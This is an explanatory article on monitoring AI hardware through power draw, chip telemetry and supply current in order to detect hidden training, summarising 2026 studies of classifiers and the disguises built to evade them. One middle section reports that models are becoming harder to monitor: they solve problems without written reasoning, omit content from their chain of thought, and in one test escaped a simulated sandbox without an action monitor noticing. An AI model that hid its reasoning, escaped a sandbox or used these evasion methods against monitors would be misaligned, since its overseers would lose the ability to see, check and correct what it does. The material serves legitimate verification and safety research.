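# Monitoring AI systems through power draw, network traffic and chip telemetry

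## What physical monitoring is and why it is being tried

Physical monitoring means trying to work out what an AI system is doing from measurable by-products of its computation, such as the current its chips draw, the heat they give off and the traffic in their cables. A by-product that carries information about the computation is called a physical side channel. More commonly, a person or a second model monitors an AI model by reading what it writes.

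Physical monitoring is being tried for two reasons. People who study international agreements on AI want inspectors to be able to tell whether a company or a state is secretly training a large model. People who work on the safety of AI agents want evidence that does not depend on a model's own words. Nearly all the experiments so far address the inspectors' problem, in which a human organisation is hiding something. There is much less evidence about models that misbehave on their own, and results from the experiments on organisations do not necessarily apply to them.

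### One prompt, seen from two places

When someone types a question into a chatbot running on a single chip, the model receives the question, any standing instructions from the company that runs the chatbot, and perhaps the results of tools such as a web search. This input, called the context, arrives as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model can directly read only its context, which doesn't include the chip's voltage or temperature unless software adds them.

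An engineer standing beside the rack could collect different data, none of which would show the text of the question. They could clamp a coil around the power cable to record the current, hold a magnetic sensor near the board, or measure the warmth of the air leaving the machine. A device on the network cable would record the number, size and timing of packets, even if their contents were encrypted. Software can also query the chip's own counters for power, temperature and how busy it is.

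### Why different work loads the chip differently

The chip is a GPU, a processor that performs many multiplications at once and has its own fast memory. The model is a long list of numbers called weights. Qwen3-14B, for example, is an openly available model with about 14 billion weights, which fill about 28 gigabytes of the GPU's memory at two bytes each. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) ran it and sixteen other models on an NVIDIA H200 while recording the chip's current.

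Running a finished model is called inference, and it has two phases. In the first, prefill, the GPU processes the whole prompt together. Each token requires roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight, or about 28 billion operations, so a 2,000-token prompt requires 56 trillion. The GPU can fetch each weight from memory once and apply it to all 2,000 tokens, so it does about 2,000 operations for every byte it moves. In the second phase, decode, the model produces its answer one token at a time, and each new token depends on the last. The GPU must fetch all 28 gigabytes again for each token, so it does only about one operation per byte, and its arithmetic units spend most of the phase waiting for data from memory. Prefill therefore shows up as a spike in power and decode as a longer, lower stretch. Commercial services process many users' requests together, which narrows the difference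 between the phases and makes the spikes less distinct.

Training, the process that produces a model's weights, repeats a cycle of three steps. The forward pass runs text through the model and compares its predictions with the real text. The backward pass works back through the model and calculates how a small change in each weight would alter the error. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) estimate that the backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass. For the example model, the two passes together take about 84 billion operations per token, compared with 28 billion for inference. They treat this extra computation as a physical constraint on hiding training, since more operations flip more transistors and use more energy.

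In the third step, the weight update, a program called the optimizer adjusts every weight slightly. This takes little arithmetic but a lot of reading from and writing to memory. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit the update, which would make it quieter than the passes before it. In their recordings, the update makes training stand out most. Heavy load alone is a poor test for training because the forward pass resembles prefill, in which the GPU also works through many tokens at once. The backward pass and the update, which inference lacks, are better evidence, as is the rhythm in which they recur.

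### Model, operator and verifier

Physical monitoring involves a model, an operator and a verifier. The model is the set of weights running on the chip. The operator controls the chips and their software, and may be an AI laboratory or a data-centre company. The verifier measures the signals without relying on anything the operator says. Under a treaty, the verifier would be an inspectorate or another government. If a laboratory monitors its own agents, the verifier could be its security team, in which case the operator and verifier are on the same side.

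Rahman and Tajdari describe two kinds of adversary. A hardware operator owns the machines and controls all the software on them. A cloud tenant rents GPU time and controls only its own programs, not the host's operating system, the hardware, or the hypervisor (the layer of software that divides a machine among customers). An AI agent that can run commands is in roughly the tenant's position. The middle column of the table is inferred from that similarity, not from experiments with agents.

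| Signal | Model limited to text | Agent with software tools | Operator with full control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current, magnetic field or heat, from the verifier's own instrument | Cannot read or falsify it | Cannot read or falsify it, but can change the real signal by changing what the chip runs | Can measure the same thing separately; to mislead the verifier, must change the work or tamper with the instrument |
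| Network packets, copied by the verifier's own device | Cannot read or falsify them | Can read and alter its own programs' traffic, but not the verifier's copy | Can read and alter all traffic before it reaches the device; must tamper with the device to alter the copy |
| Counters that the chip reports through software | Cannot read them unless someone puts them in its context | Can read them if its permissions allow; cannot falsify them unless it takes over the host | Can read, forge or replay them |

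People easily confuse a signal the model cannot see with one that nobody can fake. A model limited to text has no access to the chip's counters, but, as Gargiulo and Kulp point out, an operator could report values without measuring them, or replay the readings of an authorised job while a hidden one runs. A clamp on the power cable is visible to anyone in the room, yet software on the monitored machine cannot rewrite what it records. The model can see only what reaches its context, but whether someone can forge a signal depends on who controls the path from the sensor to the verifier. An external probe also has such a path, which needs its own protection against tampering.

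An accurate reading can still mislead if someone changes the computation being measured. Gargiulo and Kulp consider it the probe's main advantage that an operator must substantially alter the computation to evade it, whereas an operator who falsifies telemetry can leave the hidden job unchanged. A text-only model also slightly affects its own signal, since a longer answer means a longer decode phase, but it cannot read the measurement.

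### Reasoning that no longer appears in the text

The usual monitor for an AI agent is another AI model, which reviews the agent's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body that tests new models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties this arrangement relies on are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, adds that some are weakening "faster than we anticipated".

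One of these properties is that a model needs to write in order to think hard. The Institute gave models mathematics problems and did not let them write out their working. According to a Chinese news report on the results, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes. These times estimate how hard the problems are, not how long the model ran.

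A separate test on a wider set of tasks, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, gave a similar figure, probably 15 to 40 minutes, with a full range of 8 minutes to an hour. The range is wide because Astra came close to the limit of what the test could measure. Using data up to April 2026, the same researchers had forecast that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028 (their median estimate), and had expected 30 minutes only by the end of the decade.

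The Institute also asked models to leave specified content out of their written reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones but still struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The Institute gives no figure for how often models leave content out in ordinary use, when they haven't been told to.

Reading an agent's actions instead of its reasoning has weakened too. In one experiment, models tried to get out of a simulated sandbox, an enclosure that restricts what a program can reach, while a monitor checked only their actions. In the least protected version, 45% of the attempts that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 actually carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, 凤凰网 reports, against less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and it refused to try in 64% of runs, so undetected escapes came to about 16% of all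 runs. The monitor caught nearly every escape that required the most complicated actions. The Institute still considers monitoring useful, above all where misbehaviour is hard to conceal or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself. (Recent models also often consider whether they are under test, which complicates all such measurements.)

In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, OpenAI researchers Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their chain of thought as they grow more capable. They studied how well models reason without writing and how well they can control what they write. Models that predict text better after their initial training also reason better without writing. Later training by trial and reward can increase a model's control over its written reasoning.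 The researchers call both measures imperfect proxies.

A model that doesn't write out its reasoning still runs on a chip that draws power, which is the case for monitoring physical signals. But this doesn't show that a power meter would work better than reading the model's written reasoning. The computation for one token is much the same whatever the token is, so a harmful answer and a harmless one of equal length should load the GPU in nearly the same way. A model that solves a hard problem without writing out the steps also produces fewer tokens, so it leaves a shorter physical trace as well as a shorter written one. Physical signals are better suited to showing how much computation took place, and what kind, than what it was about.

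### From malware to AI training

Side channels began as a tool for attackers, who used them to help break encryption. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the research arm of the US military, wanted to use them for defence. In September 2015 it invited proposals for a four-year programme called Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security, or LADS. The programme, described in Defense One's *Pentagon takes an analog approach to securing the Internet of Things* (2015), aimed to monitor small embedded devices, such as industrial controllers, through their electromagnetic and acoustic emissions, power fluctuations and heat. DARPA's summary, *Leveraging the Analog Domain for Security*, emphasises separating the monitor from the machine it protects, so that an attacker who takes over the machine does not also take over the monitor. CIO, a trade magazine, reported that DARPA hoped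 to tell which instructions a device was executing or which part of its memory it was using.

Angelos Keromytis, who ran the $36 million programme, said there was "no way for the malware to directly reach through air" to the monitor (Bloomberg, quoted in OODA Loop's *Cybersecurity*, 2016). This argument is sound for malware confined to a device, but it does not cover an operator who owns the building and can walk up to the sensor.

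Other researchers worked on detecting covert cryptocurrency mining, in which someone uses another person's computers to earn digital money. Rahman and Tajdari describe work from 2019 by Gangwal and colleagues, who recognised mining from a processor's performance counters. Gangwal's team predicted that miners might escape detection by limiting their operations and giving up some profit. Hiding AI training involves a similar trade-off, except that the loss is in training speed. In 2023 Xiao and colleagues detected mining on GPUs from magnetic leakage. Attackers can use such leakage too. In 2022 Maia and colleagues showed that the magnetic field around a GPU's power cable reveals the structure of the neural network running on it.

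Supercomputer centres had a related problem, since their users sometimes run jobs they should not. Copos and Peisert trained a classifier on the power consumption of whole racks to pick out illegitimate jobs such as cryptocurrency mining. It reached up to 97% precision (the share of its identifications that were right) and 95% recall (the share of cases it found). Köhler, Wenzel and colleagues, in *Recognizing HPC Workloads Based on Power Draw Signatures*, tried a similar method on an IBM server. The server's built-in power readings were too coarse, so they measured at the wall socket, 200 times a second. Their classifier identified standard benchmark programs with an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 98% for one way of writing the programs and 85% for another. Conditions were favourable, because the server ran one program at a time from a set the classifier had been trained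 on, with little else running, and nobody was trying to disguise anything.

The link to AI policy came through a proposal that used no power measurements. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) asked how a government could check that nobody was using large numbers of AI chips for a forbidden training run. The paper calls the government the Verifier and the party being checked the Prover, and assumes the Prover will break the rules only if it can still appear to comply. Firmware on each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in memory. The Prover would keep a record of every training run, so that inspectors could check that the recorded run leads to the saved weights. Tracking chip sales would prevent anyone from building up an undeclared stock.

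Shavit needed all this because the rules in question could concern the training data, the method or the finished model's abilities. Training a model for a beneficial purpose takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and the two look alike from outside. A physical signal cannot distinguish them, but it can help answer the earlier, narrower question of whether a given chip is training anything. Rahman and Tajdari argue that registering chips and knowing their location is not enough if a regulator cannot tell what the chips are doing. The United States had a relevant rule from October 2023 to January 2025, which required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations.

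Physical monitoring is also attractive because it can work with chips already sold. Shavit conceded that companies had sold hundreds of thousands of AI chips, many of which lacked the security features the scheme requires and perhaps could not be upgraded. A probe on a power cable requires no changes to the chip, and every NVIDIA GPU from the Pascal generation onwards already has the basic counters that Rahman and Tajdari used.

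## Counters built into the chip

NVIDIA's driver software includes the NVIDIA Management Library (NVML), which lets programs on a machine read how its GPU is running. Data-centre staff use the readings to find chips that are idle or overheating. In a June 2026 paper presented at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), Rahman and Tajdari tested whether the same readings can expose hidden training. They recorded nine of these readings once a second.

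| Reading | What it measures |
|---|---|
| GPU utilisation (%) | Share of recent time in which the chip was running any program |
| Memory utilisation (%) | Share of recent time in which the chip was reading or writing its memory |
| Memory used (MB) | How much of the chip's memory programs have reserved |
| Power draw (W) | Electrical power going into the whole board |
| Temperature (°C) | Heat of the chip |
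| Two clock speeds (MHz) | Pace of the arithmetic units, and of the memory |
| Data sent and data received (MB/s) | Traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine, one reading for each direction |

Collecting these readings doesn't measurably slow the chip. The readings contain no text, weights or training data, which matters in rented data centres, where customers would object to an inspector looking at their files.

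GPU utilisation is a crude measure of how hard a chip is working, because it counts a program as running however little of the chip the program uses. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) compares utilisation with the arithmetic that several GPUs performed while training language models. When training on one piece of text at a time, NVIDIA chips showed 40–55% utilisation but did less than 1% of the arithmetic they are capable of. An AMD chip, the MI210, showed 100% utilisation throughout.

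### How accurate the power reading is

Most NVIDIA boards measure power by passing the incoming current through small resistors and recording the voltage across them. NVIDIA's documentation lists the readings as accurate to within 5 watts. In *Part-time Power Measurements*, Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023) tested more than 70 GPUs and checked those they could physically reach against an external meter. They found an error of about 5% instead, or 35 watts on a 700-watt chip. A percentage error makes sense if the resistors differ slightly from their nominal values.

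The percentage error hardly changes on any one card. When Yang and colleagues plotted one card's readings against the external meter, they got an almost perfectly straight line with a slightly wrong slope. It is therefore safe to compare two jobs on the same GPU, but less safe to compare two GPUs. A constant percentage error has little effect on a detector based on changes and rhythms.

Gaps in time are a bigger problem. On NVIDIA's A100, the power reading updates every 100 milliseconds but covers only the latest 25. Yang and colleagues ran the same short program on an A100 four times and got readings that ranged from 80 to 200 watts. A monitor that reads an A100 once a second gets a figure for only 25 milliseconds of that second. On the newer H100, the default reading is an average over one second, which closes these gaps but hides brief changes in power. *Characterization of Request and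 Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) instead uses the running energy total that NVML also provides, because one-second averages cannot separate short stretches of decode from the pauses around them.

The accuracy of a reading also depends on the software that fetches it. In *Guidelines for the Quality Assessment of Energy-Aware NAS Benchmarks*, Kocher, Wassermann and colleagues (2025) attached a calibrated meter to a machine with four H100s and trained hundreds of small image models on it. For each pass through the training data, readings taken directly through NVML had a correlation of 0.99 with the meter, compared with only 0.64 for readings taken through nvidia-smi, NVIDIA's command-line tool. In 39% of passes, nvidia-smi returned ten samples or fewer when it should have returned more than a hundred.

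Rahman and Tajdari made a simpler check with a smart plug on one desktop computer. During ordinary workloads, power draw at the wall rose by 0.97 watts on average for each one-watt rise in the NVML reading. Individual readings varied widely around this trend, with a typical error of 38 watts, partly because the plug also measured the rest of the computer.

### From readings to a verdict

The detector first cuts the stream of readings into windows. The main results use 30-second windows, each holding 30 values for each of the nine signals, or 270 numbers. A new window starts every 15 seconds, so neighbouring windows overlap by half.

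A program then summarises each window as 166 numbers, called features. Of these, 117 are ordinary statistics, 13 for each signal, such as the average, maximum and spread. Another 15 measure autocorrelation, which is how closely a signal resembles itself a fixed number of seconds later. A signal that repeats every ten seconds has a high autocorrelation at ten seconds. The rest measure behaviour characteristic of training or inference, such as how quickly memory use levels off after a job starts or how much of the time the chip sits idle. Readings taken once a second cannot resolve a cycle shorter than two seconds, so the individual steps of many training jobs are too short to detect as a rhythm and the features have to rely on slower patterns.

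The 166 numbers go into a random forest, a large set of decision trees. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether power varied by more than a certain amount. A program builds the tree from labelled examples, picking the question at each point that best separates training from everything else. A single tree tends to fit its examples too closely and do badly on new ones. Rahman and Tajdari's forest has 400 trees. Each grows from a different random sample of windows, and each question can use only about 13 of the 166 numbers, chosen at random, so the trees make different mistakes. Together they give a probability that a window shows training.

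Whoever uses the detector decides how high that probability must be to raise an alarm. A regulator looking for secret training might set a low threshold and accept more false alarms. A cloud company that doesn't want to accuse its customers would set a higher one.

Logistic regression, a simpler method that adds up the features with different weights, was right 89.8% of the time, against 98.2% for the forest. The number of operations a job performs for each byte it moves is also not enough to identify training. Rahman and Tajdari tested 286 configurations of non-training work on an H100, and 101 of them, mostly image recognition or prefill, fell in the same range as training.

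They also describe a version for practical use, which first decides whether the work is AI and then whether it is training. The second step ignores absolute levels of power, memory and clock speed, so an operator gains nothing at that step by matching the typical levels of a permitted job.

### Results on ordinary work and unfamiliar chips

Rahman and Tajdari collected 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine GPU models, ranging from a laptop chip to NVIDIA's B200. (The paper's breakdown by type adds up to only about 150 workloads.) The runs took about 117 GPU-hours. There were 867 training runs, 421 of them disguised, and 352 inference runs. The other 185 included scientific simulation, cryptocurrency mining, video rendering and idle chips. The largest training jobs used 70-billion-parameter models on an eight-GPU machine.

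The classifier labelled 98.2% of windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others. No run had windows in both the examples it learned from and the test, so the classifier could not score well by recognising a run it had already seen. The paper presents these figures as a baseline without disguises, but they cover 1,396 runs, nearly the whole collection, so they must include most of the disguised ones. Shortening the windows to five seconds lowered accuracy only slightly, to 98.15%.

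An inspector will sometimes encounter a GPU model that the classifier wasn't trained on. To test this, Rahman and Tajdari trained the classifier on eight models and tested it on the ninth, repeating this for each model. Accuracy was 100% on eight of the nine and above 99% on the B200. These scores are higher than the overall accuracy, probably because the new chip was running mostly workloads the classifier had already seen. Variety in the training examples mattered a great deal, as classifiers trained on only one consumer GPU were often right less than half the time on data-centre chips.

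The collection doesn't include inference for many users at once, which makes up much of the work in commercial data centres. It also has no jobs that ran on more than one machine, and none that ran on chips from AMD, Google or Huawei. The 3.06% is therefore the false-alarm rate for this mixture of jobs, and nobody has measured the rate in a working data centre.

### Training in disguise

In each of five rounds, the researchers devised new ways to disguise training as something else, measured how often the existing classifier still detected it, and then retrained the classifier with the new examples. The retrained classifier detected every disguise it had been trained on. Testing it on unfamiliar disguises is more useful, so they also left out one family of disguises at a time, trained the classifier on the others and tested it on the missing family.

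| Round | Kind of disguise | Detection before retraining | Detection of unseen disguises after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Altered pattern of chip use | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | Reduced memory, or imitation of other work | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | Training passed off as inference | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one GPU | Combinations of earlier methods | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several GPUs | Training spread across a machine | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
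| 5 | Designed with knowledge of the classifier | 6–100% | 43–87% |

On average, the retrained classifier caught 95.2% of unseen disguises in the first four rounds and 92.2% across all five. Detection stayed below 90% for five of the 20 families. The hardest family to detect, at 42.6%, combined inside knowledge of the classifier with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original model unchanged. Gargiulo and Kulp point out that this disguise slows training. Rahman and Tajdari leave measuring the slowdown for such informed evaders to future work, so its size is unclear.

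The classifier works best on large training runs, which a treaty would most need to detect. Training a large model takes many GPUs that must keep exchanging data, and Rahman and Tajdari think this traffic gives the classifier more information. A small LoRA job on one chip is easier to hide, but it is much smaller than the training runs most proposed rules cover. Such a job would matter more to a laboratory worried about someone secretly modifying a finished model.

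On the desktop computer, several disguises also put the CPU under heavy load, so the machine excluding its GPU drew 180–230 watts, compared with 68–80 watts during normal AI and scientific work. The smart plug measured this increase, which NVML does not show.

There are two reasons to treat the figures for unseen disguises as optimistic. The same researchers invented all the disguises, so the one left out may resemble the others more than a disguise invented by someone else would. They also worked only in PyTorch, the standard software for building AI models, and didn't rewrite the low-level programs that run on the chip. The results also assume that nobody can forge or replay the readings, and current GPUs don't guarantee this.

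People played the evader in every round, so no AI model tried to hide anything. If an agent with access to a GPU started a training job, the counters should change much as they would for a human customer, but no run tested this. An agent that misbehaves only in what it writes or which commands it sends is running inference, which the classifier treats as permitted.

### What an alarm is worth

A detector that is right 98% of the time can still raise mostly false alarms. Suppose a company has 10,000 GPUs and is secretly training on 100 of them, and an inspector gets one verdict on each GPU. With recall of 98.9%, the classifier flags about 99 of the 100. It also flags 3.06% of the 9,900 GPUs doing permitted work, or about 303. So about 99 of the 402 alarms are right, or roughly one in four.

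In Rahman and Tajdari's own test, 97.4% of alarms were right. The share was higher because training was more common. Their published rates imply that training made up about 54% of the test windows, so there was far less permitted work to flag by mistake.

An alarm that is correct one time in four is still useful. It raises the chance that a given GPU is training from 1% to about 25%, which could justify a closer look but not an accusation. Only about one in 9,600 of the GPUs that the classifier doesn't flag would be training. If all 100 secret jobs used the disguise that the classifier caught 43% of the time, there would be about 43 correct alarms and the same 303 false ones, so about one alarm in eight would be correct, and 57 jobs would go unnoticed.

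Repeating the check can make alarms much more reliable. If the inspector checks a second window from each GPU and acts only when both trigger an alarm, the inspector still catches about 98 of the 100 training GPUs. False alarms fall to about 9 (3.06% of 3.06% of 9,900), so more than nine in ten alarms are correct. With three windows, almost all are.

This calculation assumes that the classifier's errors are independent. In practice, a permitted job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. Suppose 99 of the 303 false alarms come from jobs that the classifier misreads every time, and the other 204 happen by chance. Requiring three alarms in a row removes practically all of the 204 but none of the 99. That leaves about 97 correct alarms and 99 false ones, and checking more windows won't improve this. The inspector would need different evidence, such as another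 sensor or a visit.

Longer monitoring also makes results worse if the alarms are combined carelessly. A day contains 2,880 separate 30-second windows, so at a false-alarm rate of 3.06%, a compliant GPU would set off about 88 alarms a day. An inspector who acted on any single alarm would end up suspecting everyone. Requiring many alarms within an hour avoids this but misses short bursts of training. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) criticizes tests on short, separately labelled recordings for a related reason, which is that a real monitor may run for hours and an evasion may start and stop in the middle of declared work.

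Another option is to pool alarms across GPUs. A large training run would set off alarms on many connected chips at once, whereas random false alarms should be scattered. However, a large permitted job that the classifier misreads would also produce a cluster of alarms.

### Other measurements made through the chip

The random forest needs labelled examples of both training and permitted work. Another paper from an ICML 2026 workshop, *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, describes a verifier that needs only examples of training. It learned the pattern of power readings from a GPU training language models of the Llama family, then measured how far each new recording was from that pattern. Training runs of Qwen, another language model family, were close to it. Inference was far from it, and so was training ResNet-50, an image-recognition model. BERT, an older language model that learns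 by filling in missing words, fell near the boundary.

The Qwen result suggests that the pattern comes from a way of training rather than one particular model. But ResNet-50 lay far from the pattern, so the verifier detects only the training of modern language models. Someone secretly training an image model would look no more suspicious than someone running inference. The study also used a single GPU under controlled conditions, and nobody tried to evade detection.

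More detailed counters can answer a narrower question, whether a model is the size its provider claims. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reads them with Nsight Compute, an NVIDIA tool that programmers use to study individual operations on the chip. The counters can test a claim about size because the amount of arithmetic and data movement in each operation depends on the model's dimensions. A customer who pays for a large model might want to check that the provider hasn't substituted a smaller one, and a regulator might want to check that a model is no larger than permitted. The experiments cover both cases on three types of GPU, and their code is on GitHub as sept-usc's *Wave*. They test whether the method accepts true claims and rejects false ones by comparing the counters with claimed sizes 25% below and 25% above the real one.

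Rahman and Tajdari report that Xu and colleagues' method identifies inference workloads with 87–93% accuracy and adds 1,200–5,300% overhead, so a job that normally takes one minute would take between 13 and 54. An inspector could use it for an occasional spot check on a few requests, but it is too slow for continuous monitoring. Its accuracy is not comparable with the 98.2% Rahman and Tajdari report for their own method, because they were separating training from other work, while Xu and colleagues looked only at inference.

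All these methods depend on someone reporting the counters honestly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the operator may have tampered with both the GPU and the computer it sits in. The inspector sends the GPU a puzzle and times the reply, without reading any counters. If the GPU is already busy, the puzzle competes with the other work and the reply comes late.

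The researchers built four such tests. One requires a random search that many parts of the chip can share, and another requires a long chain of multiplications in which each step must wait for the one before. A third uses large matrix multiplications, the operation that dominates AI work. When the researchers ran language models on the same GPU, replies to the tests slowed down, and larger models generally caused longer delays. Running the tests continuously also slows the legitimate work and uses extra power.

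The fourth test measures memory. The inspector fills 60 gigabytes of an H100's memory with random data and, at unpredictable moments, asks for a calculation that needs all of the data. If the operator has moved some of it elsewhere to make room for a model, the GPU has to fetch it over a slower connection, and the reply takes more than 350 milliseconds longer. Monfared and colleagues detected a model with 72 billion parameters this way, because loading it pushed some of the data out and delayed the reply. The test uses little power and hardly slows other work that still fits, but it occupies most of the chip's memory.

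Monfared and colleagues ran these tests alongside inference but not training, and they give no rates of missed or false detections. A late reply shows that something else is using the chip but doesn't identify it, so the tests are better suited to a rule that certain chips must stay idle than to one that allows inference and forbids training.

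## Current drawn by a single GPU

Two experiments from autumn 2026 measured the current in the supply cable of an NVIDIA H200 instead of using the chip's own counters. In September, Gargiulo and Kulp used examples to teach a classifier to recognise training. In November, in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Tom Kimpson of the University of Melbourne instead recorded the current drawn by the work an operator had declared, then looked for anything that differed from it.

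### How a coil measures current

Both experiments used a Rogowski coil, a thin coil of wire bent into a ring around a cable. Current in the cable produces a magnetic field, and when the current changes, the changing field induces a voltage in the coil. This voltage is proportional to how fast the current is changing, so a circuit called an integrator adds it up over time to recover how the current varied. The ring opens, so an engineer can fit it around a live cable.

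A steady current induces no voltage in the coil, so the probe cannot show the average current a GPU draws, which is mainly what the chip's own power counter reports. The probe responds to changes in current at frequencies from 34 Hz to 30 MHz. It also misses current that reaches the GPU through its slot in the computer, because it sits on the separate supply cable.

A training step can last a second or more, which is too slow for the coil to sense directly. The coil can still pick up the step through a fast ripple in the current, whose strength changes as the chip moves from one phase to the next. Both detectors divide the recording into 2-millisecond frames and calculate the ripple's strength in each. The resulting curve, called the envelope, shows the slow changes in the chip's activity.

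### Why a weight update leaves a dip

In *LLM-PowerTrace*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) recorded GPU power ten times a second during 1,788 fine-tuning runs, which train an existing model further. The forward pass produced a short stretch of high power, and the backward pass produced a longer, more variable one. The backward pass lasts longer because a typical layer needs two large matrix multiplications, compared with one in the forward pass.

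The weight update comes next. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for every weight. For each weight, the GPU reads four numbers (the weight, the result of the backward pass and the two averages), does about a dozen operations, and writes three numbers back. If each number takes two bytes, the GPU moves 14 bytes per weight and does about one operation per byte, much the same as in decode. *FORGE* (2026), a paper on saving memory during training, also concludes that memory bandwidth, not arithmetic, limits this step. The ripple in the current therefore weakens until the next forward pass begins.

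Other events cause dips too. Wang and colleagues found that when a training program pauses to save a copy of the model, power drops almost to the level of an idle GPU. Power also drops when an inference server runs out of requests. A detector therefore has to identify the kind of dip as well as measure its depth. Gargiulo and Kulp found that the ripple during an update was mostly at low frequencies, whereas an idle H200 produced mainly high-frequency noise and a tone at 500 kilohertz (kHz, thousands of cycles per second).

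Almost all of the useful signal lies below 20 kHz. Higher frequencies made up less than 1.5% of the signal's power in every phase of training and in inference, and the phases differed most below 200 Hz. An inspector therefore doesn't need a very fast instrument, which reduces the cost. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded nearly 10 million readings a second, but their classifier's accuracy stayed between 92% and 97% as they cut the rate in steps to 38,000.

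### A classifier trained on examples

Gargiulo and Kulp made 930 ordinary recordings, each five seconds long. They recorded seventeen openly available language models, with 4 to 21 billion weights, each doing inference and three kinds of training, for a total of 170 inference recordings and 510 training recordings. The other 250 covered 25 workloads unrelated to AI models, such as sorting numbers, copying memory and sitting idle.

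A program reduces each recording to 30 features, 22 describing how the ripple is spread across frequencies and eight describing the envelope, including how regularly it repeats. None of the features depends on the absolute size of the signal. As in the practical version of Rahman and Tajdari's detector, the first step classifies the work as AI or not, and the second classifies it as training or not.

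The classifier was right 97% of the time on models it had not seen, compared with 55% for always answering "training". For each model, the training and inference recordings used the same amount of text at once, so the classifier had to distinguish the tasks themselves. The inference recordings contained only passes that resemble prefill, which makes the test demanding because prefill is the part of inference most like training. They did not include decode, the phase in which a chatbot writes its answers.

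The researchers then disguised training as inference in four ways and made another 680 recordings. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, a procedure they call hardening. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, a version of LoRA (the small-scale fine-tuning method that was also the hardest case for the on-chip classifier), it caught only 48–88%, depending on the version of the test.

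In the LoRA disguise, the weight update filled about 1% of the recording, or some 50 milliseconds. Features calculated over the whole five seconds hardly register such a short event. Gargiulo and Kulp therefore added a rule that looks for a single dip, whose depth they define as

depth = 1 − (average ripple in the quietest 20 milliseconds ÷ median ripple in the whole recording).

A steady signal has a depth close to 0. The disguised LoRA recordings had a median depth of 0.68, meaning the ripple fell to about a third of its usual strength. If the classifier labels a recording "inference" but the dip is deep enough and more than half of the signal's power lies below 10 kHz, the rule changes the label to "training". With this rule, the detector caught at least 98% of the LoRA recordings.

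Gargiulo and Kulp set the required depth just high enough to add no false alarms among their ordinary recordings. When they set it using some recordings and tested it on others, the rule added 0.6 percentage points of false alarms in one version of the detector and 2.5 in another. They also designed the rule after learning which disguise got past the classifier. The 98% is good evidence that the dip survives this disguise, but weaker evidence of how the detector would do against a disguise designed to evade the rule.

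Disguises also slow training down. On the four models for which Gargiulo and Kulp measured the slowdown, disguised training processed 28–69% less text per second than ordinary full fine-tuning, so a job would take about 1.4 to 3.2 times as long. The LoRA disguise reduced speed by 34–69%. Undisguised LoRA is usually much faster than full fine-tuning, so someone who would have used LoRA anyway loses even more speed.

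Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worried that making training 20% slower might be enough to make it look like inference, and thought a government could easily tolerate that. The measured slowdowns are larger, and three of the four disguises failed anyway. But a government determined to break a treaty might still accept a job that takes 1.4 or even three times as long, so the slowdown alone is unlikely to deter it.

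### Checking a chip against its declared work

Scher and Thiergart also worried that a verifier would probably train a classifier on its own chips and software, which might differ from the operator's. They proposed what Kimpson calls a signature check. Inspectors get temporary access to the operator's code, confirm that a chip is running an approved job, and record its signal. After their access ends, they monitor only the signal, and they investigate if it stops resembling the recording. This makes evasion harder, because the signal must resemble one particular job rather than merely look unlike training.

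Even temporary access is sensitive, since the code could be among a country's most closely guarded secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors might have to live on site, with limits on their contact with home. But the signal should depend very little on what the text is about, so inspectors could record it using harmless questions and never see the sensitive ones.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes a variant in which the verifier makes the recordings on similar hardware of its own. This requires less access to the operator's chips, but recordings made on one machine must be valid for another, and the approach may be vulnerable if someone has built a hidden flaw into the hardware. The report also warns that an operator might find a way to do the declared work in fewer chip-hours without changing its signature, in which case the verifier would overestimate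 the computing used for that work.

Nuclear inspectors face a similar choice. Yan and Glaser's *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament* compares two ways to check that an object is a real warhead. The attribute approach tests for agreed properties, such as containing more than 2 kilograms of plutonium, much as a classifier looks for properties of training. The template approach, like a signature check, compares the object's radiation with a recording from a warhead that inspectors believe to be real.

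According to Yan and Glaser, specialists generally consider templates harder to cheat. But a template made from a fake warhead is worthless, and Yan and Glaser call proving that the reference warhead is real the most fundamental challenge. Inspectors could choose the reference warhead at random from deployed missiles, on the reasoning that a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes. Random choice helps less with GPUs because, while a warhead stays the same object, a chip can do declared work one minute and secret training the next. Inspectors therefore need to know what the chip is running while they record.

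### A detector that knows only permitted work

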